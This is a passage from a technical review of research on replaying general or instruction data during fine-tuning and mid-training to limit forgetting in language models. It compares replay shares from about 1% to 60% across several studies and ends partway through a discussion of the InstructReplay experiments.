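| Target data | Fine-tuning with replay | Mid-training baseline | Replay in mid-training | Best mid-training schedule, with target data allowed earlier |
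|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87× | 2.77× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| FineMath | 1.49× | 6.37× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| StarCoder | 1.09× | 9.92× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

The caption of the paper's first figure lists gains of 1.87× and 2.06× for FineMath, but the results sections report both for Flan. The abstract presents them as maximum gains without naming a target, which agrees with the results sections.

Kotha and Liang show the best replay fraction for Flan only on a graph, but the non-zero fractions they list are 25%, 50%, 75% and 87.5%, so the best was at least 25% of the steps in the second stage. They add that Flan tolerated more replay than StarCoder did. Because they tested nothing between zero and 25%, the 1.87× gain is no evidence that 1% or 5% replay would improve performance on instructions.

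Kotha and Liang report that replay improved the loss by about the same amount for all three targets. The multipliers differ because the reference curves differ. Where extra data would lower the loss quickly, it takes less of it to match the same improvement. The multipliers therefore don't show that replay helps instruction data more than code.

The mid-training baseline lowers the learning rate sharply over the last 10% of the run and does not reset the optimiser. For Flan, this change alone gave a 2.77× gain, more than replay added to standard fine-tuning. Adding replay multiplied that gain by 2.06, for a total of about 5.7×. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release checkpoints saved before the final drop in the learning rate, along with the optimiser state. A developer who has such a checkpoint may gain more from using it than from replay, though combining the two helps more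 than either alone. In the mid-training setting, replay also gave fairly consistent gains for models up to four times as large.

### Tests on models with 8 billion parameters

Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't have the model's original training data, so they used public substitutes.

The first test used the instruction-tuned version and WebLINX, a collection of human demonstrations of web browsing. With the hyperparameters from the original WebLINX paper and no replay, the model scored 32.86%. Mixing in general instruction data from OpenHermes or UltraChat, two public collections, raised the score by up to 4.5 percentage points. Replaying demonstrations from Mind2Web, another web-browsing collection, helped less, so the gain probably didn't come from training on more browsing data. Without replay, tuning the weight decay, a standard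 regulariser that shrinks the weights, raised the score by less than 2 points.

The 4.5 points are the best result over several replay fractions, so a developer who had to choose the fraction in advance should expect somewhat less. The scores also come from an offline evaluation, which does not require the model to complete tasks on live websites.

In the second test, they trained the base version on 200 million tokens of Basque, a language that makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Replaying text from SlimPajama, a public substitute for Llama's pretraining data, raised accuracy by up to 2 points on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning. A wide range of replay fractions helped. When they trained on more Basque text, replay lowered the loss on Basque by less, but it still raised accuracy.

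The web-browsing and Basque tests both support the claim that replay can improve the target task in a model of useful size, but neither tested replaying raw text during instruction tuning. The web-browsing model replayed instruction data, and the Basque model replayed raw text while learning from other raw text. Only the Flan experiment combined an instruction target with pretraining text, and it measured loss in a 150-million-parameter model. A lower loss on Flan means the model predicts Flan's text better, but it may not follow a new user's instructions better.

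### Two explanations

Kotha and Liang offer two reasons why training only on target data might work badly, one of which is instability. In all their settings, the training loss jumped well above its starting value in the first few steps of fine-tuning before it fell. Higher learning rates made the jump larger but still gave a better final loss. Replay reduced the jump slightly. It might help by making the change of data less abrupt, or by lengthening this stage so that the model has more time to recover. But Kotha and Liang did not remove the jump by other means to see whether the advantage of replay disappeared, and they call for more experiments on whether the jump does any harm.

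The other explanation is overfitting, which Kotha and Liang illustrated with a linear regression in 400 dimensions. A "pretraining" regression first estimates one set of coefficients from plentiful general data. The target task has slightly different coefficients, and a second regression estimates the correction from a small number of noisy target points. With fewer than 400 points, it can fit every label exactly, including the noise, and they found that the resulting error could be worse than that of random guessing. Adding general data to the second regression reduced the error considerably.

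The algebra shows why. Let X_t and X_r hold the target inputs and the replayed inputs, one per row, and let e_t and e_r be the errors that the pretrained coefficients leave on them. When there are enough points for a unique solution, the estimated correction is

w = (X_tᵀX_t + X_rᵀX_r)⁻¹ · (X_tᵀe_t + X_rᵀe_r)

The pretrained coefficients already fit the general data, so e_r is almost pure noise, and each replayed point is evidence that the correction should be zero. With m replayed points, X_rᵀX_r equals m times the identity matrix on average. Replay therefore acts much like ridge regression with a penalty of strength m on the squared size of the correction. Unlike replay, ridge regression doesn't bring in the noise in e_r. In Kotha and Liang's simulations, a well-tuned ridge penalty did much better than a well-tuned amount of replay.

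If language models behaved in the same way, a good enough regulariser could replace replay. Kotha and Liang tried weight decay as the natural equivalent of the ridge penalty, but its effect was small, noisy and weaker than that of the best replay fraction. However, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the ridge penalty in the regression pulls the coefficients towards their pretrained values. He and colleagues tried a closer equivalent, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. It reduced overfitting less than replay did, which suggests that replay does something that simple penalties on the weights don't.

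Overfitting is the better supported of the two explanations, because Kotha and Liang's language models overfit when trained on too many repetitions of the target data. If overfitting is the reason replay helps, replay should help less when target data are plentiful, as the shrinking improvement in Basque loss suggests. That would also explain why Iyer and colleagues saw so little benefit when they tuned OPT-30B on about 1,500 tasks. A developer with a few thousand hand-written examples therefore has more reason to expect replay to improve the instruction task than one with millions.

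### Putting instruction data into pretraining

In the mid-training experiments, Kotha and Liang also tried moving some of the target data from the second stage to the first. For Flan, the best such schedule had a data efficiency of 4.80×, against 2.06× for replay alone. On a logarithmic scale, which suits multipliers, replay alone delivered 46% of the available gain for Flan, 67% for FineMath, and all of it for StarCoder. Someone who could change only the last stage would therefore miss more than half of the possible improvement on Flan, the instruction data.

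When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the StarCoder data into the first stage, replay in the second stage no longer helped and sometimes made the loss worse. Replay also helped much less with Flan and FineMath once some of the target data came earlier. They interpret this to mean that replay matters most when the second stage differs most from the first.

In the mid-training runs, 32 passes over the target data take up 32 of the 1,024 steps. If all of these passes are in the second stage, that stage lasts 32 steps without replay, 64 at 50% replay, and 256, a quarter of the run, at 87.5%. At about 97% it would take up the entire run, with the target data spread evenly throughout. Raising the replay fraction therefore spreads the target data through general text. Moving 75% of the target data into the first stage does this too. It leaves only eight steps of pure target data at the end, and the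 model has already seen that material, so replay has little abrupt change or concentrated repetition left to soften.

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested early exposure with much more data. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of which came from a 300-million-token collection of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. A 5% share repeated the collection about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until the loss on unseen text stopped falling, so that models without early exposure could make as many passes as were useful.

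Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Models with early exposure matched the best result of ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens for music, 1.56 times fewer for proofs and 1.40 times fewer for chemistry. They also forgot less general text during fine-tuning, because they began it with a lower loss on the specialised data and so needed to adapt less.

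Baek and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning on music with 10% and 20% general text mixed in, tuning the learning rate separately for each share. For the model without early exposure, 10% replay lowered the loss on unseen music. This supports Kotha and Liang's central claim in a larger model, with 75 times as much target data and a smaller replay fraction. But the model still did much worse than one that had seen music during pretraining and used no replay. Baek and colleagues describe it as an open question why mixing music into pretraining helps so much more than mixing general text into fine-tuning.

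Early exposure can hurt performance when the target set is small. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, the benefit shrank as pretraining grew longer and could become negative in runs of 120 billion tokens or more. Even a 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens repeats a 3-million-token set 67 times. Adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens, at a share of 1%, worked better for the 30-million-token set, but the model still overfitted the 3-million-token set. An instruction set the size of InstructGPT's would be near the bottom of this range. For a set that small, replay during tuning may be the safer choice even for a developer who controls pretraining.

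The two papers also differ on which data need early exposure. Baek and colleagues found that early exposure helps most when the target data are unlike the pretraining text. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the reduction in loss grew from about 2% to 5% as they cut the proportion of Japanese in the ordinary pretraining text from 10% to 0.1%. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, early exposure added the most benefit for Flan, the target most similar to C4, and none for StarCoder, the least similar. The experiments differ in units, data sizes and learning-rate schedules, so neither result refutes the other, but a developer can't yet use similarity to web text to decide when to introduce instruction data.

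### Early exposure and later fine-tuning

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, asked whether early exposure also helps a skill survive another round of training. They pretrained each model on C4, taught it a target skill by post-training it on either Flan or a music collection, and then fine-tuned it on either chemistry text or the other of those two datasets. Most of the models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. A second group had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

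For early exposure, they mixed post-training data into pretraining, using at most one full pass over it. A full pass was 300 million tokens, or about 3% of pretraining for the small models and 1.5% for the large ones. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, apparently an earlier account of the same work, also describes the amount as a few per cent.

Early exposure barely changed how well the small models did on music immediately after post-training, but after the final stage on chemistry, models with more early exposure had retained more of the music. A developer who compared the models just before release would have missed this difference. Baek and colleagues found an immediate benefit, perhaps because their models saw the specialised data many times during pretraining rather than at most once.

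Models with early exposure had also seen the music data more often in total. To separate timing from quantity, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass over the music and varied how much of it came during pretraining. A larger early share worsened the loss right after post-training but improved the loss after the final stage. They conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. But they also report that retention kept improving as the early share rose, so a middle value seems best only if the developer also cares about performance before the final stage. In *Resistance to Forgetting*, a preliminary student report, Feng had found the best result right after post-training with an even split, whereas the later paper found it with all the music in post-training, so the ideal split evidently depends on details of the training.

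A single comparison could mislead, because with a lower learning rate in the final stage, a model keeps more of the old skill but learns less of the new one. Feng and colleagues therefore trained many versions of each model with different settings and plotted the loss on the old skill against the loss on the new one. They kept only the versions that no other version from the same method beat on both measures. These versions form the method's frontier. One method is better than another if its frontier lies closer to zero on both axes.

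Early exposure improved the frontier for the small models in all four combinations of skill and final task. For the large models, it improved the frontier when the skill was music. When the skill was Flan, it made no noticeable difference to the frontier, but it did improve the trade-off between retaining Flan and retaining general web text. When Flan was replaced with Tulu-3-SFT, a more modern instruction mixture that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, early exposure improved the large models' frontier with music as the final task.

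Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network. In any one direction of the input, such a network multiplies the input by u·v, where u and v are weights in the first and second layers. If the correct multiplier is s and inputs in that direction have variance σ², the loss is σ²(uv − s)², and its gradient with respect to u is

2σ²(uv − s)·v

The gradient with respect to v is the same with u in place of the last factor. In a direction that only the post-training data use, σ² is zero during ordinary pretraining, so u and v stay near zero. During post-training σ² is positive, but because u and v are so small, both gradients almost vanish and the weights hardly move. The network has to learn the new skill by altering directions that other tasks also use, and the final stage overwrites them. With early exposure, u and v grow during pretraining and post-training can build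 on them. The final stage does not change u and v because σ² is zero again.

The protection depends on the final task not using the specialised directions. This is plausible when a model learns music and then chemistry, but less so when an instruction-tuned assistant later learns another task in the same chat format, since the new examples would probably activate many of the same features.

A test on OLMo-2 7B gives some support at a more realistic size. Feng and colleagues trained the public instruction-tuned model on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 of its original instruction examples. Loss rose less on familiar examples, meaning those the pretrained model already predicted well. Among examples on which the instruction-tuned model had done equally well, the familiar ones showed about a quarter as much forgetting as the unfamiliar ones. This is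 a correlation in a finished model, and familiar examples may differ in other ways that make them easier to retain.

In the same experiments, Feng and colleagues tested whether replay adds anything to early exposure. During post-training, they either mixed in 1% of C4, following Bethune and colleagues, or applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each step to discourage overfitting. In the small models, both methods improved the frontier further and also helped models without early exposure. Replay thus protected the newly learned skill, as well as older general knowledge, during the next round of training.

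In models with 1 billion parameters, replay at either 1% or 10% had little effect on this frontier, though it still preserved performance on general web text. Feng and colleagues suggest that this agrees with Kotha and Liang's finding that replay matters less once the model has seen some target data in pretraining. But replay also had little effect on the large models without early exposure, so early exposure can't be the whole reason. Dropout still helped the large models keep the target skill, and combining early exposure, dropout and replay gave the best frontier. However, dropout increased the loss on general web text in many configurations, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a poorly tuned dropout rate.

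## The view that retention takes a large and fitted share

Kalra and colleagues' figure of 60% to 70% is far above the 1% rule, but it comes from one model and one kind of new data, and they recommend that developers measure the share for each case. Other researchers also fit the share to the case, but their figures are lower. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mid-training or from continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a pretrained model further on raw text from a new domain. It is therefore only indirect evidence about instruction tuning.

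### How far a model can step before it forgets

Each training step moves the weights in a computed direction, and the learning rate sets how far they move. A step that lowers the loss on mathematics may raise the loss on web text, depending partly on the step's length. Kalra and colleagues use the term "pre-training basin" for the region of weights where the loss on the pretraining text stays low, and they measure how long a step can be before it leaves that region.

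Let θ be the weights, Δ the update direction computed from the new training mixture, and L_web the loss on web text. The relative critical learning rate is the smallest rate at which one step raises the web loss:

η_c = the smallest η > 0 for which L_web(θ − ηΔ) > L_web(θ)

Relative critical sharpness is 2/η_c. When it is high, even a short step raises the loss on the old text.

A standard approximation shows what replay does to this limit. For short steps, the change in web loss is about

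−η · gᵀΔ + ½ · η² · ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the web loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature. If the update points partly downhill on the web loss, gᵀΔ is positive. The web loss then falls at first as η increases, and exceeds its starting value only when η is larger than 2gᵀΔ / ΔᵀHΔ. If gᵀΔ is negative and the curvature is positive, a step of any size raises the web loss. Web text in the batch adds its own gradient to Δ, which increases gᵀΔ and allows a larger step.

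The measurement takes little compute. The program tries a rate, doubles or halves it until the web loss crosses its starting value, and then narrows the interval by bisection. With a good first guess, this requires five or six evaluations of the loss.

### Web text and mathematics in OLMo-2 7B

Kalra and colleagues took the OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from the end of pretraining. They mixed its pretraining web text with the mathematical part of OLMo 2's mid-training data in different proportions and computed update directions for each mixture, without changing the weights. They then measured relative critical sharpness for web text and several test tasks.

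When the mixture was mostly mathematics, sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other tasks, so the longest safe step was about a tenth of what those tasks allowed. Adding web text lowered this sharpness, but as the mixture approached pure web text, sharpness rose for MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and these tasks then limited the step. The curves crossed at a web share of about 0.7, which was the predicted best share because it allows the longest step that is safe for every task.

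To test the prediction, they trained the model on a range of mixtures at several constant learning rates, with each run lasting 16,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. GSM8K accuracy was usually highest with little web text and a high learning rate, which took the model out of the basin, whereas MMLU accuracy held up best with settings that kept the model inside it. The best balance was at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a web share of about 0.6, or roughly 600 million tokens of web text and 400 million of mathematics.

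The agreement between 0.7 and 0.6 is encouraging but loose. The prediction describes a single step from the pretrained weights, and the sharpness may change over the 16,000 steps that follow. The best balance also depends on how much a developer values a point on MMLU relative to a point on GSM8K. Kalra and colleagues say that someone who cares only about mathematics should train mainly on mathematics at a high learning rate.

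Kalra and colleagues repeated the sharpness measurement with OLMo 2's full mid-training mixture, which also contains encyclopedia articles, academic papers and instruction data. The measurement predicted a best web share of about 60%, somewhat above the 47% that OLMo 2's developers had used, but they did not train a model to check this. The model evidently still learned quickly with the original 47%, since its GSM8K accuracy rose from 25% to 58% after 5 billion tokens of mid-training.

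### What the learning rate changes

The learning rate and the share of web text can partly substitute for each other. A low rate may stay below η_c even when the mixture contains little web text. A higher rate needs more web text to raise η_c. The 60% figure therefore applies to a particular learning rate, and a developer who uses a lower one may need less web text.

However, *Forgetting in Language Models* found that in the small models that learned English and then Spanish, lowering the learning rate below a certain point lengthened training without further reducing forgetting. Models pretrained at a higher learning rate also forgot less, so the right tuning rate and replay share depend partly on pretraining decisions that an outside developer can't change.

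### A study in which 5% to 10% was enough

Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, arrived at a much lower share. They continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories with questions such as where a character has gone. Their runs totalled between 10 million and 1 billion tokens, with 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% coming from DCLM-Edu, a collection of educational web text. They measured retention as average accuracy on eight general tests, including MMLU.

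Replay of 5% to 10% was enough to maintain that average, and more brought no meaningful benefit. The study gives the same range for every run length, so it is not evidence that longer training needs a larger share. Longer training does need more replayed text in absolute terms, since 5% is 500,000 tokens in the shortest run and 50 million in the longest. Accuracy on bAbI stopped improving at about 316 million training tokens, and both bAbI accuracy and general knowledge declined slightly at 1 billion.

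Spiegelhalter and colleagues needed far more replay to keep the model's accuracy on GSM8K, which they had left out of the average. They had to raise the share of DCLM-Edu above 80%. They found no formatting errors, but the model had begun to make real mistakes, such as counting only 16 screws for 16 table legs that need two each. They suspected that DCLM-Edu contains too little mathematics, because SmolLM2's developers had deliberately increased the proportion of mathematics in its pretraining data.

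When 15% of the replay budget then went to AugGSM8K, a set of problems modelled on GSM8K, total replay of only 5% to 25% removed the decline and raised accuracy well above its original level. At 5% replay, the added problems made up 0.75% of all training tokens. These problems are so similar to the test that some of the improvement must be new learning, not retention. Even so, needing a very large amount of replay can be a sign that the replayed text lacks material that would preserve a particular skill.

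### Setting the share during training

A fixed share also ignores the fact that forgetting builds up over time. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, adjust the share at every step according to how much the model has forgotten. For each training step, the program draws twice as many sequences as it will use, half from the new domain and half from the old data. It scores them as follows:

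- A sequence of old text scores its current loss minus its loss under the original model. This is the amount of forgetting on that sequence.
- A sequence of new text scores its current loss minus its loss under a specialist, a copy of the model that has already trained on the new domain alone. This is the amount still to learn.

The program trains on the highest-scoring half of the sequences, regardless of source. Suppose two legal passages score 0.30 and 0.05, an old page of mathematics scores 0.12, and an old news article scores 0.01. The program then trains on the legal passage that scored 0.30 and the mathematics page.

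At the first step, the current model is the original model, so every piece of old text scores zero and replay is essentially absent. As training goes on, legal passages score lower and forgotten text scores higher. In experiments on legal and German text, with models of 4, 9 and 12 billion parameters, replay grew to between 19% and 32% of the batch by the end. The program also replayed more of the kinds of text that a model without replay forgot most. (*MSSR* (2026), which deals with successive fine-tuning tasks, uses the opposite schedule, with a high replay share that decays.)

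Thede and colleagues compared this method with fixed shares. The table gives their results for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an open Nvidia model, after training on 12.4 billion tokens with legal text as the new domain. The old text came from the model's own pretraining data.

| Replay share | Loss on unseen legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in task accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
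| 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Replay on Demand (21% on average) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |

Replay on Demand did slightly better than a fixed 20% share on all three measures. Each result comes from a single run, but similar patterns appeared with German text. When Thede and colleagues kept the average share the same and only chose sequences by score within each source, the results were worse, so varying the share itself seems to help.

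Replay on Demand worked less well without the original pretraining data. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained on German with Nemotron's data replayed as a substitute. The method averaged 16% replay and limited the rise in general loss to 0.028, against 0.035 for a fixed 17% share. But task accuracy fell by 6.1 points, against 5.2 for the fixed share. Loss on another model's pretraining text was evidently an imperfect measure of what Qwen was forgetting.

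Replay on Demand also relies on a value judgement, because it treats a given reduction in loss as equally valuable on old and new text. A developer could reasonably weight them differently. Thede and colleagues calculate the replay share that would result from giving every token the model has seen the same importance. Nemotron's pretraining corpus had about 20 trillion tokens and the new corpus about 5 billion, so λ in the mixed objective would be about 4,000, which corresponds to 99.98% replay. Choosing any practical share therefore means favouring the new data, and how far to favour it depends on what the developer wants from the model.

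Another approach is to estimate the best share of old data before each training stage. In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) train one adapter, a small set of additional weights, on the old data and another on each new dataset. They blend the adapters in different proportions to imitate different data mixtures, measure the loss of each blend, and fit a curve to find the best mixture. They tested this on models with 150 to 530 million parameters that learned five kinds of text in succession. The fitted shares gave better results than a fixed 10%. They attribute the 10% figure to Bethune and colleagues, whose rule of thumb is actually 1%. Hu and colleagues also used the method in instruction tuning, where the old data were earlier instruction sets rather than raw text.

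### Shares in open recipes

Published mid-training shares vary widely among open models. OLMo 2's 47% share applies to its 50-billion-token mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a smaller share for its successor, whose 100-billion-token mixture included 22.5% general web pages, 5% web pages on science and technology, and 5% scientific PDFs. The developers kept this material, after stricter filtering, to avoid shifting too far from the pretraining data.

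Two recipes use smaller replay shares. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture with 10% high-quality pretraining data, which the developers kept to preserve the model's knowledge and limit overfitting. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), replay falls from 13% to 9% during mid-training. However, ZGCM-1's mixture lists web text separately from replay, and 15% of Beam's mixture is new general-knowledge data, so both models trained on general text beyond the replayed data.

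A high replay share can still come from a narrow part of the pretraining data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses 50% replay in runs of 600 million tokens, but all the replayed data comes from the formal-logic part of the pretraining corpus. It may do little to preserve skills that formal logic does not exercise.

The shares partly reflect how much specialised data the developers had. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the composition of OLMo 2's mid-training samples at three sizes. Mathematics makes up 20.8% of the 50-billion-token sample but 10.8% of the 300-billion-token one, though the larger sample repeats the mathematical data four times. Such figures show what developers chose, but neither they nor the finished model shows how well a different share would have worked.

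All of these shares apply to mid-training, so they don't settle whether the instruction tuning that follows should contain raw text. OPT-IML's 5% and Code Llama's 8% are documented cases of raw text in the instruction stage, but they date from 2022 and 2023. Jupiter-N, a newer recipe, used replay data made up of existing post-training data and text generated by the model.

The boundary between pretraining and instruction tuning has also become less clear. About 17% of OLMo 2's 50-billion-token mixture and 6% of Olmo 3's consisted of instruction data, so these models were trained on instructions and raw text together before instruction tuning began. If Kotha and Liang are right that replay matters less when the model has already been trained on target data, such models may gain less from raw text during instruction tuning.

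### Why the figures range from 1% to 60%

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| Work | New data | Share | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 0.3 to 30 million tokens of specialised text | 1% of sequences | Loss on web text |
| Spiegelhalter and colleagues | bAbI stories, in runs of 10 million to 1 billion tokens | 5% to 10% of tokens | bAbI accuracy and the average of eight general tests |
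| Thede and colleagues | Legal or German text, in runs of about 12 billion tokens | 16% to 24% on average | Loss on new and old text, equally weighted |
| Kotha and Liang | 4 million tokens of instructions, with many passes | At least 25% of steps | Loss on the new data |
| Kalra and colleagues | Mathematics, in runs of 1 billion tokens | About 60% of the mixture | GSM8K and MMLU accuracy |

The amount of new data accounts for part of the range. Under Bethune and colleagues' scaling law, with its constants for scientific papers and a fixed model size, the part of forgetting that replay can reduce would be about three times as large with the roughly 400 million tokens of mathematics in Kalra and colleagues' best run as with 9 million tokens. Reducing it to the level that 1% replay gives with 9 million tokens would take a replay share of about 5%. This calculation extends the law well beyond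 the data behind it, but it suggests that a larger training set alone can't raise the share from 1% to 60%.

Differences between the old and new text explain less about how much replay is needed than one might expect, since 1% replay worked best in Bethune and colleagues' experiments where the new text was least familiar. The match between the replayed text and the ability a developer wants to keep may matter more. In the bAbI study, the replay share needed ranged from 25% or less to more than 80%, depending on that match.

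Learning rates are hard to compare across the studies. Spiegelhalter and colleagues used a peak rate about 17 times as high as the one at which Kalra and colleagues found their best balance, yet needed much less replay. But their model was smaller and their batches were eight times as large, and both affect how high a rate a model can tolerate. A fairer comparison would divide each model's rate by that model's relative critical rate, which only Kalra and colleagues measured. The number of steps also matters. Bethune and colleagues measured their models when the loss on the new text was lowest, whereas Kalra and colleagues trained for a fixed 16,000 steps, whether or not the model had begun to forget more than it gained.

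Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how researchers measure success. In the legal experiment, 10% replay removed 77% of the rise in general loss but only 45% of the fall in task accuracy. A developer might therefore stop at 10% when judging by loss, but would have reason to go to 50% when judging by task scores. The researchers also have different aims. Bethune and colleagues, like Spiegelhalter and colleagues, look for the smallest share beyond which more replay adds little. Kalra and colleagues look for the best compromise between two test scores, which can lie far above that point. Kotha and Liang chose their share for performance on the new data, and found that replay also greatly reduced forgetting of general text.

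For instruction tuning, dataset size is the most useful guide to which of these results applies. A hand-written set the size of InstructGPT's falls within the range Bethune and colleagues tested and is far smaller than the training runs behind the 60% figure. Code Llama's instruction tuning ran for about 5 billion tokens, longer than Kalra and colleagues' runs, so a developer working at that scale has more reason to test large replay shares.

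## The view that replay should be in the assistant's format

Many developers take a model that already follows instructions and teach it something more, such as medical facts or a programming language. Unlike a base model undergoing its first instruction tuning, for which raw text is the natural material to replay, this model has assistant behaviour to lose. People use it almost entirely through the chat template, so that is where they notice forgetting.

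Shi and colleagues therefore argue that an instruction-tuned model should rehearse assistant responses. Kotha and Liang had similarly mixed public instruction data into the training of their web-browsing model, but they did so to improve its browsing. The studies behind the 1% and 60% figures replayed raw text in base models, so they can't show which format is better for an instruction-tuned model.

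### Why the replayed context matters

Replay acts on the model's predictions of tokens in the replayed text, given the text before each token (its prefix). In an assistant's answer, the prefix includes the user's request and the template's markers, which are absent from a web page. Keeping predictions steady after one set of prefixes affects predictions after others only because the same weights produce them all.

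Shi and colleagues express this with an approximation. For a small change δ in the weights, a penalty on changes in the model's next-token probabilities is roughly

½ · δᵀHδ, where H is the average of JᵀKJ over the replayed prefixes.

J measures how changes in the weights affect the model's next-token scores after a given prefix, and K depends on the original probabilities of those tokens. A weight change that doesn't alter the predictions after any replayed prefix incurs no penalty, even if it greatly alters the model's answers to users. If a developer replays only raw text, tuning could in principle make every answer curt without any penalty. Experiments are needed to measure how much replaying raw text protects the model's answers.

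### Hard and soft targets

Ordinary next-token training on replayed text uses hard targets, because it raises the probability of the exact token that comes next. A penalty on distance from the old outputs uses soft targets, the frozen original model's probabilities for every possible next token. The usual measure of the gap between the two models' probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

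KL = Σ p₀(v) · log( p₀(v) / p(v) ), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary,

where p₀ is the original model's probability and p is the tuned model's. It is zero when the two models agree.

Take again the invented model that names the Loire and the Seine 30% of the time each, and two other rivers less often. Suppose that each name is a single token and that one saved answer is "Loire". As long as the tuned model keeps the original probabilities, soft targets don't change it. A hard target raises the probability of "Loire" and lowers the other three, even though the model had not drifted. Across many answers sampled from the original model, these changes cancel out, because each river appears as often as the model would name it. Hard targets sampled from the original model therefore train the tuned model toward the same probabilities as soft targets, but with more noise.

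Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) apply the same reasoning to whole texts in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*. The divergence between the two models is the average of log p₀(x) − log p(x) over texts x sampled from the original model. The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, so a developer can reduce the divergence by minimising the average of −log p(x), which is the ordinary training loss on the sampled texts.

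Hard and soft targets are no longer equivalent when someone other than the model wrote the saved text. If that author always answers "Seine", hard targets teach the model to answer "Seine" too. Soft targets still train the model to keep its original probabilities, and the author's text only determines the prefixes at which training compares the model with its original version.

### The InstructReplay experiments

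Shi and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. They trained each model separately on two collections of facts, which gave six settings. One collection came from technical documents on energy and engineering. The other came from biomedical articles published online between May and August 2026, after the release of all three models, so the models had probably not been trained on most of its facts before. Each collection had 9,600 question-answer pairs for training.

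For replay, Shi and colleagues took 9,600 prompts from a public instruction dataset, divided equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, coding and translation. Before training, each model answered every prompt once, in at most 512 tokens. The researchers kept all the answers without checking whether they were correct. InstructReplay then trains the model on these answers with soft targets and on the new facts with ordinary hard targets.

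To measure acquisition, they asked each model 512 reworded questions about the facts it had been taught. Three other language models judged the answers, and an answer counted as correct if at least two judges found all the core facts in it. Acquisition is the rise in the percentage of correct answers. Forgetting is the average fall in score across five tests: IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 (mathematics problems), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and HumanEval+ (programming). A gain on one test counts as zero, so it can't offset a loss on another.

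SmolLM3, for example, answered 83 of the 512 biomedical questions correctly before training and 198 after training with InstructReplay, so its acquisition was (198 − 83) / 512, or 22.5 percentage points. It lost 3.3 points on IFEval, 7.0 on BIG-Bench Hard and 10.9 on HumanEval+, and nothing on the other two tests. Its forgetting, the average loss across the five tests, was 4.3 points. Without replay, its acquisition was 20.9 points and its forgetting was 43.0.

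Averaged over the six settings, acquisition was 15.2 points and forgetting was 28.1 with standard fine-tuning, compared with 15.5 and 2.4 with InstructReplay. Other methods that avoid general replay did less well. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, gave only 5.1 points of acquisition and 13.7 of forgetting. Having the original model rewrite the new training answers in its own words gave 12.7 and 11.5. RAFT, which combines rewriting with soft targets, gave slightly more acquisition than InstructReplay, at 16.2 points, but 14.0 points of forgetting.

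Shi and colleagues score each method by subtracting forgetting from acquisition, and InstructReplay scored highest of the eight methods in every setting. Its lead over the strongest competitor was clear only with the biomedical facts. With the engineering facts, the confidence intervals for the difference all included zero, even though the researchers had used two of those settings to choose the weight of the replay loss. They also trained InstructReplay and its two strongest competitors three times in each setting, and InstructReplay did better in 35 of the 36 comparisons between corresponding runs.

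### What the replay variants isolate

Shi and colleagues also changed the replayed material, who wrote it, or the form of its targets, while keeping the replay loss weight and training schedule fixed. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over the six settings.

| Replayed text | Author | Targets | Acquisition | Change in IFEval | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.2 | −44.9 | 28.1 |
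| Answers from the new training data | The new dataset | Soft | 14.0 | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text sampled from the start token, without the chat template | The model | Soft | 15.6 | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| Answers to general instructions | The instruction dataset | Hard | 15.7 | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| Answers to general instructions | The model | Hard | 15.0 | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| Answers to general instructions (InstructReplay) | The model | Soft | 15.5 | −2.6 | 2.4 |

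Acquisition varies little, so the variants differ mainly in how much the model forgets. Small differences in acquisition are also unreliable. On the engineering questions, the judges reached no majority on 128 answers each for start-token replay and hard-target replay of the model's own answers, compared with only 30 for InstructReplay.

Soft targets explain little of InstructReplay's success. With the model's own answers to general instructions, switching from hard to soft targets reduced forgetting only from 3.1 to 2.4 points. The confidence interval for the difference in overall score included zero in all six settings. The largest difference was on HumanEval+, where scores fell by an average of 5.7 points with hard targets and 1.0 with soft ones, but the researchers used only 64 of its problems. A small effect is mathematically expected for text that the model wrote itself.

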